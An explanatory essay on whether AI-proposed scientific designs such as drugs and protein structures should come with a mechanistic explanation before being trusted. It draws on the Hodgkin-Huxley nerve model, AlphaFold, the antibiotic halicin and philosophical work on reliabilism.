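# Should AI-proposed scientific designs come with a mechanistic explanation before they are trusted?

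## Predictions, designs and mechanisms

AI systems now propose proteins, drugs, materials and scientific instruments, and some of these proposals work although nobody, including the systems' builders, can explain why. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what to do with them. Some hold that a tested record of correct predictions is reason enough to rely on a system. Others want every proposal to come with a causal account that people can check. Critics of that requirement reply that somebody then has to decide whether to trust the account, and a few of them would prefer a working simulation to any explanation in words.

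Suppose a group of chemists is looking for a molecule that blocks an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) in a harmful bacterium. A model has ranked a large set of candidates and given the top one a score of 0.94, with no explanation. Making that molecule would take a chemist weeks, and the group can make perhaps twenty of the candidates. Should this be one of them? Would it matter if the model could also produce a paragraph on why the molecule should work?

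The molecule is a design, which is a proposed object or procedure (a molecule, material, device or treatment) that should have a stated effect. The score stands in for a prediction, which is a claim about what people will observe, with or without a reason. Every design includes a prediction, since anyone who proposes the molecule is claiming that it will stop the enzyme.

A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and causal steps that produces an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, which slows the escape of heat. An older definition, in Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms*, also required the resulting changes to be regular. The encyclopedia's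 minimal definition drops that condition to include mechanisms that work only once. The older condition is worth keeping for designs, because a drug, for example, has to work repeatedly.

An explanation here means an account that names the mechanism. Prediction does not require one. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that a barometer lets people predict sunny weather but does not explain it. He cares about the difference because knowing the mechanism lets people work out much more about what would happen under changed conditions, including conditions nobody has yet observed, than knowing only the regularity does.

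### The nerve impulse

The standard example of a model that does both jobs is more than seventy years old. A nerve impulse is a brief swing in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, studied it in the giant nerve fibre of the squid with a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen level and records the current that flows. They split the current into a sodium part, a potassium part and a small leak. The sodium part, for instance, is

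I_Na = g_Na (V − V_Na)

where V is the voltage, V_Na is the voltage at which the net flow of sodium stops, and g_Na is the conductance, a measure of how easily sodium gets through. The conductances change with voltage and time, and most of the work went into describing how. For potassium they wrote

g_K = ḡ_K n⁴, with dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here ḡ_K is a constant, n runs between 0 and 1, and the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. The sodium equation needed a third power and an extra term to represent the flow shutting off again.

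They then calculated what the fibre would do with nothing holding its voltage fixed. The Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley’s modelling of the action potential* puts the labour at over a million separate calculations on a hand-cranked machine. Out came the height and shape of the impulse, its speed along the fibre, and the period afterwards in which the fibre is hard to fire again, all in fair agreement with measurement. Hodgkin and Huxley had taken every constant from the clamp records and adjusted none of them to fit the impulse. (One result stayed wrong without a satisfactory reason: the calculated exchange of potassium was too large.)

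The equations also help a reader work out why the fibre behaves as it does. A rise in voltage lets sodium in quickly, which raises the voltage further, and a slower outflow of potassium brings it down. The equations reproduce and explain the odd fact that the fibre may fire when an experimenter switches off a current that was pushing the voltage away from the firing level. The current lowers the potassium conductance and lifts the block on sodium, and both effects briefly outlast it.

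How much the Hodgkin-Huxley model explains is disputed. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured potassium crossing the membrane only where four charged particles had moved into place, with n as the share of particles in position. They warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture, and that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* recounts that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the pores through which the current flows. Craver concludes that the equations only described the impulse, and that later researchers explained it as they found the machinery. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues instead that the model does explain the behaviour of the whole cell, as the combined result of many small events whose details it leaves out.

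The 1952 text fits a split verdict better than Craver's. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to have established that changes in permeability are a sufficient explanation of the impulse, but they said they did not know how the membrane changes its permeability. They therefore had a mechanism for the impulse without one for the permeability changes that produce it. Every explanation stops at some level, so anyone who demands a mechanism with a design also has to say which level is enough.

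### What AlphaFold does

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* discusses the nerve equations alongside AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, as a case where prediction is separated from explanation. AlphaFold predicts protein structures rather than designing proteins, but it is the best-documented example of an opaque system that works.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Refolding experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen in 1961 showed that, with some exceptions, the sequence of amino acids encodes the shape (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). Calculating the shape from the sequence remained an open problem for half a century. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues,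 2021) describes how the second version of AlphaFold does this.

1. The user enters the sequence.
2. Search tools look through databases for related proteins and line up their sequences position by position. The alignment is informative because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. The program can also take in the known structures of a few relatives.
3. A neural network keeps two tables of numbers, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of positions. Its 48 processing blocks use each table to update the other. Some updates work on triangles: the distances among three points have to be consistent, so what the network holds about A–B and B–C limits A–C.
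4. A final stage turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and rotates them into place.
5. The network runs several times over, taking its own output back in. The user receives three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, and a confidence score for each amino acid.

In 2020 the developers entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. Its median error along the backbone of the chain (leaving out the worst-fitting 5%) was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also found that AlphaFold's confidence scores tracked its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 over 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data.

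This output gives a biologist a predicted structure and a fair idea of how far to rely on it, but no explanation of why the chain folds that way. The coordinates do not show which forces pulled the chain into shape or in what order its parts came together.

Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, follow an earlier division of the "folding problem" into three: the balance of forces that makes one shape stable, the route by which the chain gets there, and the prediction of the final shape from the sequence. They judge AlphaFold close to achieving only the last. The route is a real puzzle. A chain of 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and trying them all at 10⁻¹⁵ seconds each would take some 10⁸⁰ seconds, yet proteins fold fast. AlphaFold's output has no bearing on how. Nor does a predicted shape show that the protein would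 hold together. Balasco and colleagues gave the program versions of a small protein, Gbeta1, with up to eight mutations, each of which could on its own completely destabilise the protein in experiments. AlphaFold returned the normal folded shape. (Whether the network has nonetheless absorbed some physics is a separate dispute, as is whether its output counts as knowledge, which Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues it does.)

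Not everyone thinks the gap matters. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* counts the basic problem as solved for most proteins and dismisses as semantics the objection that a solution implies understanding, though it also says the program does not cover how a protein folds or how it moves afterward. That view is reasonable for a biologist who needs one shape, but less so for somebody studying Alzheimer's disease, which involves misfolded proteins. *Pathfinder* reports that almost no computational method predicts folding routes accurately. The chemists with their enzyme could have trouble too, because many enzymes change shape as they work. For one of them, adenylate kinase, AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed form, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. Designing a molecule to fit the open form would take more than that prediction.

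### Why the molecule works and why the model chose it

When the chemists ask "why this molecule?", they may be asking why it would block the enzyme, which is a matter of chemistry, or why the model gave it 0.94, which depends on the training data and the arithmetic inside the network. People often confuse these two questions.

The steps of a model's computation can easily be mistaken for a physical mechanism, as AlphaFold shows. To see how their network reaches its answer, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra read-out stage for each of the 48 blocks, which turned the network's state at that point into a shape. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate shapes per protein. For some proteins, the right shape appears within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the pieces rearrange through nearly the whole depth of the network. Played in order,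 the shapes look like a film of a protein folding, but the note to one of the published videos mentions "unphysical configurations", with parts of the chain drawn out into long strings. The film is good evidence about how the network works, but no evidence about the route a chain takes in a cell.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The read-out stages reduce this opacity a little, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reduce it further by finding readable structure inside trained networks. Success would explain how the model arrived at its design, but it might not explain how the enzyme works.

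The paragraph that an AI system might print beside its molecule is a supplied explanation, meaning an untested account of the design's mechanism produced by the system that proposed the design. It is often also a post hoc explanation, which a person or system constructs after the output to make it intelligible, and which need not match how the output came about. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason matches what drove the output. A true explanation can be unfaithful, as when the paragraph correctly states that the molecule fits a pocket in the enzyme, but the score came from the molecule's resemblance to antibiotics in the training data. Reporting the resemblance would be faithful but would teach the chemists almost nothing about the enzyme.

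The mechanism matters more for a decision about this one molecule. But they should also want to know about the resemblance before believing the model's next hundred scores, because a model that relies on resemblance to known drugs is likely to do badly on molecules unlike any of them.

### How much to ask for

A demand for "an explanation" can mean very little or a great deal. For the enzyme blocker, the range looks roughly like this.

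| What the chemists ask for | What they get with the molecule | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The formula and the score | A test of the molecule itself |
| An account in words | "It inhibits the enzyme by binding to it" | Very little, short of testing the molecule |
| A mechanism with testable consequences | It grips one named amino acid in the enzyme, so an enzyme without that amino acid should keep working | An experiment on the altered enzyme |
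| A model that can be run | Equations that give the enzyme's speed at any dose | Any measured speed that disagrees |

An account in words is the weakest of the real demands, and Craver describes how such accounts go wrong. Terms such as "inhibit", "activate" and "encode" often stand in for missing steps. They do no harm as acknowledged placeholders, but they create an illusion of understanding once people forget that the steps are missing. Craver also distinguishes models of how something could work from models of how it actually works, and a fluent paragraph may offer only the first kind.

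Hodgkin and Huxley first supposed that a negatively charged carrier moved sodium across the membrane. The relation between current and voltage that this implied agreed reasonably well with their measurements. But the idea also implied that, after a sudden change in voltage, a large outward current should come before the inward one. Their records showed no sign of it, so they gave up the detailed mechanism. The idea would have survived if they had stopped at the first agreement, or stated it too vaguely to imply anything about the outward current. A checked mechanism is therefore one whose own separate predictions people have tested and found to hold.

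Machines can provide mechanistic explanations, at least in narrow fields. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The deep networks behind most current predictions commonly lack such explicit theories.

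A model that can be run need not contain a mechanism, even though it looks like the most demanding thing to ask for. Ptolemy's astronomy gave usable positions for the planets, but nobody now thinks its circles upon circles explain why planets move. AlphaFold can be run too, but that doesn't make it a mechanistic model. People who ask for a runnable model usually have in mind one whose parts stand for parts of the system being modeled, as the sodium and potassium terms do in the nerve equations.

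The practical question is whether an explanation lets the chemists do fewer experiments or only moves their trust from the score to the explanation. The likelihood ratio of a check is the rate at which working designs pass it divided by the rate at which failing designs pass it. Multiplying the odds that a design works by this ratio gives the odds after it has passed. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 candidate molecules work, and reviewers find the supplied explanation convincing for 18 of those 20 and for 294 of the 980 failures. The ratio is 90% over 30%, or 3. The chemists now have 312 molecules to test instead of 1,000, but only about one in seventeen of those will work. If the system writes equally convincing explanations for the failures, the ratio is 1 and reading them does not help the chemists choose. They could raise the ratio by testing the stated mechanism, for example on the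 altered enzyme. That is also an experiment, and it saves work only if it takes less work than making and trying the molecule, or if one test settles the question for many molecules.

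## The case for trusting tested predictions without a mechanism

The chemists with the unexplained molecule could do without an explanation. They could look up how often molecules with scores near 0.94 have worked, make the most promising ones, and test whether they stop the enzyme. Many scientists, and some philosophers, would welcome an explanation but think a good record and a passed test are enough to rely on a design without one.

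A prediction may be called "tested" because chemists tested the proposed molecule itself, or only because they tested the model on other molecules. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works can rely on tests of that drug in patients, while a biologist who uses an AlphaFold structure for an unmeasured protein relies on tests of the model on other proteins. Trust is much easier to defend for the drug, but people often cite drugs to defend something closer to the AlphaFold case.

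### Reliability instead of inspection

Reliabilism is the view that a process deserves trust if it is usually right, whether or not anyone understands it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no guide to the next one. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism.

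1. A computation is opaque to anyone who cannot reach and check every step that leads to the result. For most scientific computing, no human being has the time or memory to do so.
2. If believing a result required checking every step, scientists would have no good grounds for believing most of their simulations.
3. People do have good grounds for many beliefs they have never checked in this way, because the beliefs came from a process that yields far more truths than falsehoods.
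4. So a scientist who gets a result from a reliable simulation has good grounds for believing it without inspecting the steps.
5. The scientist still needs reasons to think that the simulation is reliable, and these have to come from outside it.

Goldman's version does not include step 5. For him, it is enough that the process is reliable, even if nobody can show that it is. Durán and Formanek thought this fit science poorly, because scientists spend much of their time checking their methods. They therefore also want reasons for trusting each check, but they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

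Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which check whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. The second is robustness, meaning that differently built models agree. The others are the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they think is rather weak by itself. Verification can check little in the chemists' network, because nobody wrote it to solve a known equation. The chemists would have to rely on measurements, the model's record and perhaps agreement with a differently built network.

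In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the argument to machine learning and warns against inferring reliability from an accuracy score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just memorised noise. Durán still argues that such an output does not justify calling anyone a criminal. He holds that a reliable algorithm also needs sound methods, competent experts and a research community able to reject bad work.

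That seems right about the face classifier, but the example is slightly awkward for a reliabilist. People dismiss the classifier largely because of what they already know about faces and crime. Without that knowledge, a reader would have had little to go on except the classifier's excellent score. So experts appear to use some causal knowledge when they judge it.

Durán's opponents want "transparency", by which he means tracing how an algorithm reaches its output. His example is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that a team using a system called BenevolentAI picked out as a treatment for COVID-19. The system could display a chart linking the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán treats the chart as a view into the algorithm, but it is also a proposed mechanism for the drug, which people can test in a laboratory. Even if nobody needs to see inside the algorithm, people may still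 need to know how the drug works.

### Guesses that somebody tests later

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) defends opaque systems on narrower grounds. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they establish whether the ideas are right. Scientists are not expected to justify a hunch, so if a network's output serves as a hunch and the finding rests on other evidence, the network's opacity does not weaken the finding.

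One example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, but the suspicion was too vague to work with. A team trained a neural network to predict one algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The team then found that three geometric quantities contributed most to the accuracy. They wrote down a conjecture, constructed knots that were counterexamples to it, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so mathematicians can check it without trusting the network.

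In the other case, a network trained on past earthquakes predicted where aftershocks would strike with a score of 0.85, on the same scale as the face classifier's 0.954. The best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found that three, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. They did not have to show that the network represented those quantities internally. Duede argues that the improved theory is supported by its own physics and predictions.

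Both cases end with a proof or a better theory, so they give weaker support than they first seem to for never having a mechanism. But the argument still applies to the enzyme blocker. The 0.94 is a reason to make the molecule, but the evidence that it works comes from measuring it on the enzyme.

Duede does not extend this to outputs that people accept as findings in themselves, such as protein structure predictions. He thinks success on held-out data gives these some support, but usually less than a scientific discipline demands, and the model's opacity keeps researchers from supplying the rest. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism would let a well-supported track record justify belief in the result directly. So Duede's argument covers a tested molecule, but only computational reliabilism offers much to a biologist with an untested structure.

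### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have often relied on drugs that work before anyone could explain why. Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, but researchers still do not fully understand how, according to Babic, Cohen and Savulescu in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). Nitrofurans, a family of antibiotics, came on the market in the 1940s, and very little is still known about their mode of action, according to *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*. Doctors had used nitroxoline, another antibacterial drug, for decades before the study *Uncovering nitroxoline activity spectrum, mode of action and resistance across Gram-negative bacteria*, which found no sign that it has a specific protein target.

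The philosopher Alex John London, on whose work Babic and colleagues draw, used this history in a 2019 argument about AI. He argued that knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy, so doctors are unlike the structural engineer, able to explain a bridge from well-understood causes, whom critics of opaque systems tend to have in mind. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it helps. They also adjust treatments for age and other illnesses based on associations that they often cannot spell out. On London's view, an opaque but accurate system would not be a radical departure from these practices.

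He then argues that theories in medicine are often less trustworthy than trial results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors similarly trusted a theory of drug action when they gave women with advanced breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it, but they developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers usually have some idea of how they should work.

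London concludes that a general preference for explainable systems would lead to more deaths where those systems are less accurate. I think his evidence better supports a different conclusion.

His examples are strong evidence against relying on plausible explanations that nobody has tested separately, such as the theory behind radical mastectomy, which surgeons had not checked when they adopted the operation. They are weaker evidence against relying on mechanisms that have passed their own tests.

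London also limits his claim by asking regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which people have tested it. One network that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia rated people with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. London replies that the estimate was correct for patients who get the usual treatment, but that using it to decide who needs treatment would be a mistake. A design is always a proposal to change something, so by this standard trust in the molecule has to come from testing it, not from the associations behind the chemists' 0.94.

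Two papers from 2026 make the case against relying on explanations more directly. Babic and colleagues look at tools that explain an opaque model's decision by fitting a simple model around one case, such as a refused loan. A straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere, so the account that fits one applicant may not fit the next. They would rather ask whether a decision is justifiable. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge. Trust in paracetamol likewise comes from trials and from the standing of the institutions that run and review them. (Babic and colleagues write mainly about decisions that affect people, such as who gets a donated organ, and nothing in their argument stops a chemist from offering a mechanism as one of the reasons for a molecule.)

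Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a dilemma in using a simple model to explain an opaque one. If the simple model matched the opaque one completely, the opaque one would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. If it does not match, people cannot be sure the explanation is faithful. They recommend that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They also distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence on a system that performs consistently.

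Drug regulators already work in a similar way. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, but not necessarily a full account of its mechanism, according to People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), which reports on a discussion among scientists in Shanghai. One of them, Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that biologists work with black boxes all the time and that a cell is as complicated as Shanghai. He wants AI predictions to agree with reliable data and to give results that other people can reproduce.

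Daniela Rhodes, a structural biologist, agreed that treatments have often come before explanations, and said that any drug has to go through rigorous trials, whether a chemist or an AI designed it. She was more cautious about untested predictions, and said AlphaFold is "a really good prediction, but it's still a prediction". Rhodes grew the first crystals of the nucleosome core, a structure that packs DNA inside chromosomes, in 1976, and determining its atomic structure took another 21 years. Levitt does not think that computer simulations can replace clinical trials.

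### Halicin

The best-known AI discovery of this kind is the antibiotic halicin, which Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and their colleagues reported in 2020. They began with laboratory measurements of whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict the result from a molecule's structure. (*Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* reports a training set of 2,560 molecules, 120 of them active. On either count, about one in twenty was active.) The measurements recorded only whether the bacteria grew, not how a molecule worked.

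The team then applied the network to collections of molecules it had not seen, including the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds. They ranked the candidates by score and favoured those that were available, looked unlike existing antibiotics and, as *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* notes, showed no apparent toxicity. This led them to SU3327, a known inhibitor of a human enzyme, and they renamed it halicin. It killed a wide range of bacteria in the laboratory, and *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* reports that in mice it worked against *Clostridium difficile* and a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists every standard drug.

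The team worked out halicin's mechanism by studying the compound itself, since the network's prediction did not include one. Bacteria draw energy from a difference in acidity that they maintain across the cytoplasmic membrane, which encloses the cell's contents. Halicin collapses this difference, which *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* describes as a novel way for an antibiotic to work. The team also used the network to screen more than 107 million molecules from the ZINC15 database and found eight more antibacterial compounds that look unlike known antibiotics. Two of the eight worked against a broad range of bacteria, including some with common forms of resistance.

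Halicin is a very strong case for trusting tested predictions without a mechanism, and it fits Duede's argument very well. Requiring a mechanism from the network first would have delayed the discovery, and the evidence that halicin kills bacteria does not depend on the network.

The later evidence is more mixed. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin is less novel than it looks. Like two older antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, it has a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) on a five-membered ring.

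Bacteria may also become resistant to halicin. In 2024 *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reported growing *Staphylococcus aureus* for 90 days in half the dose that normally stops it, after which the dose needed to stop it had risen from 8 to 64 micrograms per millilitre. A veterinary study from the same year, *Halicin*, used the same strain and the same half dose and found no change after 40 transfers to fresh medium, while the dose of a standard antibiotic needed to stop the strain rose 32-fold. The length of exposure may account for the disagreement. The resistant bacteria in the 90-day study had 18 small mutations in their genes, one of them in a gene where mutations matter for resistance to metronidazole. This hints that the nitro group is involved, though any of the 18 could be responsible. A chemist who fully understood the mechanism would have known from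 the start whether to worry about resistance.

Researchers have continued to design first and look for mechanisms afterwards. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* reports that its AI-designed molecules failed against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that also resists nitrofurans. The researchers inferred that the molecules probably act in a similar way to nitrofurans. But the new molecules have a different chemical bridge in the middle, which might let them attach to proteins directly, so the researchers ran further experiments to find out.

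### AlphaFold and the untested structure

Scientists usually do not test an AlphaFold prediction itself in a later experiment. The AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, most of which nobody has measured, and Zakharova observes that most scientists who use these structures take them at face value. She argues that, as a result, three plausible claims cannot all be true.

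1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human being knows it or has any way of getting at it.

If AlphaFold's predictions of unmeasured structures are knowledge, then by the second claim some known principle of protein folding must support them. No scientist knows such a principle. If there is one, it is somewhere in the network's weights, where nobody can read it, and by the third claim it does not count.

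Zakharova keeps the first claim because scientists routinely treat good predictions as known before anyone confirms them. For decades, physicists treated the existence of black holes as known because general relativity predicted them. She keeps the second because a record of success does not seem to be enough. Someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know from this that their own ticket has lost. And if a "science guru" had a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, nobody would count the next prediction as knowledge or give the guru the prize. She accepts that people know paracetamol reduces fever without knowing how, but says this is not scientific knowledge that it will work in a particular case.

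So Zakharova gives up the third claim. Her defence relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and does not have to be in anyone's head. On his account, something counts as scientific knowledge if it can be put as a statement, if working safeguards filter out falsehoods, and if it feeds into further research or decisions. A reviewed textbook on a library shelf contains knowledge even while nobody is reading it. Somebody could still open that textbook, but Zakharova goes further and argues that knowledge does not require access at all. In her view, access was only ever the usual way for knowledge to serve its function.

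The weak point in Zakharova's argument is her assumption that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding at all. She grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether it would be the real principle or a set of shortcuts. The Gbeta1 experiment that Balasco and colleagues described counts against the real principle, because a network that had it should have detected mutations that destroy the fold. Zakharova also considers a weaker claim, which would admit predictions produced from enough data with good error-filtering. She objects that this claim only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, but reliability may be enough for a biologist who needs a structure quickly.

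Winsberg (2026), in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, doubts that a simple principle underlies protein folding. Newton could describe planets, cannonballs and tides with four equations because the fine detail of those objects barely affects their motion. Nobody has to track a planet's atoms to predict its orbit. In a protein, the hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and surrounding water all act at roughly the same scale and all matter at once. Winsberg sees no reason to insist that every part of nature has a simple theory. This is a good argument against requiring such a theory, but a weaker one against asking for a mechanism, which can be messy and local. For example, chemists can test the causal claim that a molecule grips a particular amino acid without having a general law of folding.

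### When the next design is unlike the tested ones

Every version of reliabilism is conditional. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) refers to "relevant circumstances" and treats reliability as a defeasible reason, one that further facts can overturn. A reliabilist therefore has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

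Suppose the chemists have already made 100 molecules that scored above 0.9, and 60 of them worked. Of the 100, 90 resembled known antibiotics, and 59 of those worked, while only 1 of the other 10 did. If the next molecule scoring above 0.9 resembles no known antibiotic, the relevant success rate is 1 in 10, not the overall 60%. With only ten trials, though, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. In general, narrowing the class makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it.

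AlphaFold's confidence scores partly answer Zakharova's lottery objection by sorting predictions into better and worse groups, but only if the scores stay accurate on the new proteins.

The difficulty is hard to avoid in the search for antibiotics, because researchers want molecules unlike those that bacteria already resist, and *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* says that older computer models often fail on such molecules. The researchers who discovered halicin deliberately searched beyond familiar molecules.

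Whether halicin was outside the group depends on what counts as similar. Its overall structure is far from that of known antibiotics, but it has close relatives if judged by its nitro group. The relevant similarity is in how the molecules kill bacteria, which is a question about mechanism. A reliabilist can reply that similarity can be tested without theory, by hiding a whole family of molecules from the network during training and then measuring how well it predicts them. This check is sensible and takes less work than finding a mechanism, but somebody has to decide what makes a family, and the check covers only families that chemists already have.

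The same question comes up with patients. A trial also covers only the kinds of people who took part, and Rhodes pointed out that many drugs have historically been tested mainly on men within a limited age range. Levitt, who expects computer models of virtual patients within a decade, accepted that such models might not be able to make predictions for people with rare conditions.

Reliabilists can accept this and reply that if a design is very different from anything in the record, the record gives it little support and it has to pass its own tests. That answer is reasonable for a molecule that a chemist can make in a few weeks and try on bacteria in a dish, but it helps much less with a design that nobody can test before relying on it.

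## The case for requiring a mechanism with each design

Supporters of requiring a mechanism worry most about designs that a track record does not cover, but they usually want one for other designs too. They argue that a person who knows how a design works can predict where it will fail, look for side effects that would otherwise go untested, and correct the result or build on it. They also argue that unexplained results pile up and affect one another. Some add that understanding the world is worth pursuing even when it brings no other benefit.

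### Where a design stops working

Suppose the chemists know that their molecule binds to a specific amino acid in the enzyme. They can then predict that a bacterium with a different amino acid at that spot will survive the drug, and look for such bacteria before they treat anyone. With only the 0.94, they would find out when a treatment failed.

In the essay *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) argues more generally that when people don't know how something works, they cannot easily predict how it will cope with unusual situations. He gives two examples in which MIT students fooled Google's image classifier. They altered a photo of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, and the classifier became completely confident that it showed guacamole. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier took it for a rifle from every angle. Zittrain thinks a system with a recognisable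 theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least fail where people fail.

These are failures of a predictor on inputs chosen to cause them, and they bear more on the model that scored the molecule than on the molecule itself. But Zittrain also says that a theory gives people advance warning, because they notice when it stops fitting, and this applies to the molecule too. A reliabilist can watch the success rate, but it falls only after treatments have started to fail, whereas someone who knows the mechanism can check an earlier step, such as whether the molecule still binds the enzyme in bacteria from new patients.

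The warning covers only the causes that the mechanism includes. The chemists would know to worry about an altered enzyme, but not about bacteria that pump the molecule out before it reaches the enzyme.

### Side effects that nobody thought to test

Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, blocks PDE5, an enzyme that breaks down cyclic GMP. Cyclic GMP is a small molecule that relaxes the muscle in blood vessel walls. Nitrates, which doctors give for chest pain, make the body produce more of it. Anyone who knows both mechanisms can predict that taking the two drugs together may lower blood pressure dangerously, which separate trials of each drug would not have revealed.

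Zittrain points out that people often discover a new drug's harmful interactions only after it reaches the market. He says the number of tests needed to find these interactions grows exponentially as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply. That is true if every possible combination counts. Counting only pairs or groups of three slows the growth, but 100 drugs still make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody will test them all, and knowing the drugs' mechanisms gives researchers a good reason to test some combinations first.

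*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (Bertl and Sinno, 2026) applies the safety argument to AI systems that propose drugs. In one of its invented scenarios, an opaque network recommends a COX-2 inhibitor (an anti-inflammatory painkiller) for a brain disease. A system that explains its proposals also mentions the drug's known stomach problems and a possible interaction with blood thinners. This scenario gives limited support, since a database already lists those risks and a pharmacologist could find them by looking up the drug's name. The sildenafil case is better evidence because the warning would follow from the two mechanisms even if nobody had recorded it.

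However, an explanation of how a molecule produces its intended effect does not cover everything else the molecule does. Knowing that sildenafil blocks PDE5 would prompt a chemist to check similar enzymes, including one in the retina that sildenafil also affects, which is why some users see a bluish tinge. But that knowledge would give the chemist no reason to check an unrelated protein that the molecule happened to fit.

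### Correcting a result and building on it

If an AI-designed enzyme blocker is too weak, chemists who know which part of it touches the enzyme can redesign that part. Without that knowledge, they can only go back to the model for another candidate.

According to Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, if AI systems produced theories that nobody could follow, scientists could find it harder to identify errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, explain results to non-specialists and connect findings in different fields. The Transmitter gives an example of a connection between fields. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the brain's visual area respond to edges at particular angles. Their finding suggested that the brain builds up a picture from simple features, an idea that later inspired the neural networks used in computer vision. A model that only predicted when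 each cell would fire would have given engineers much less to build on.

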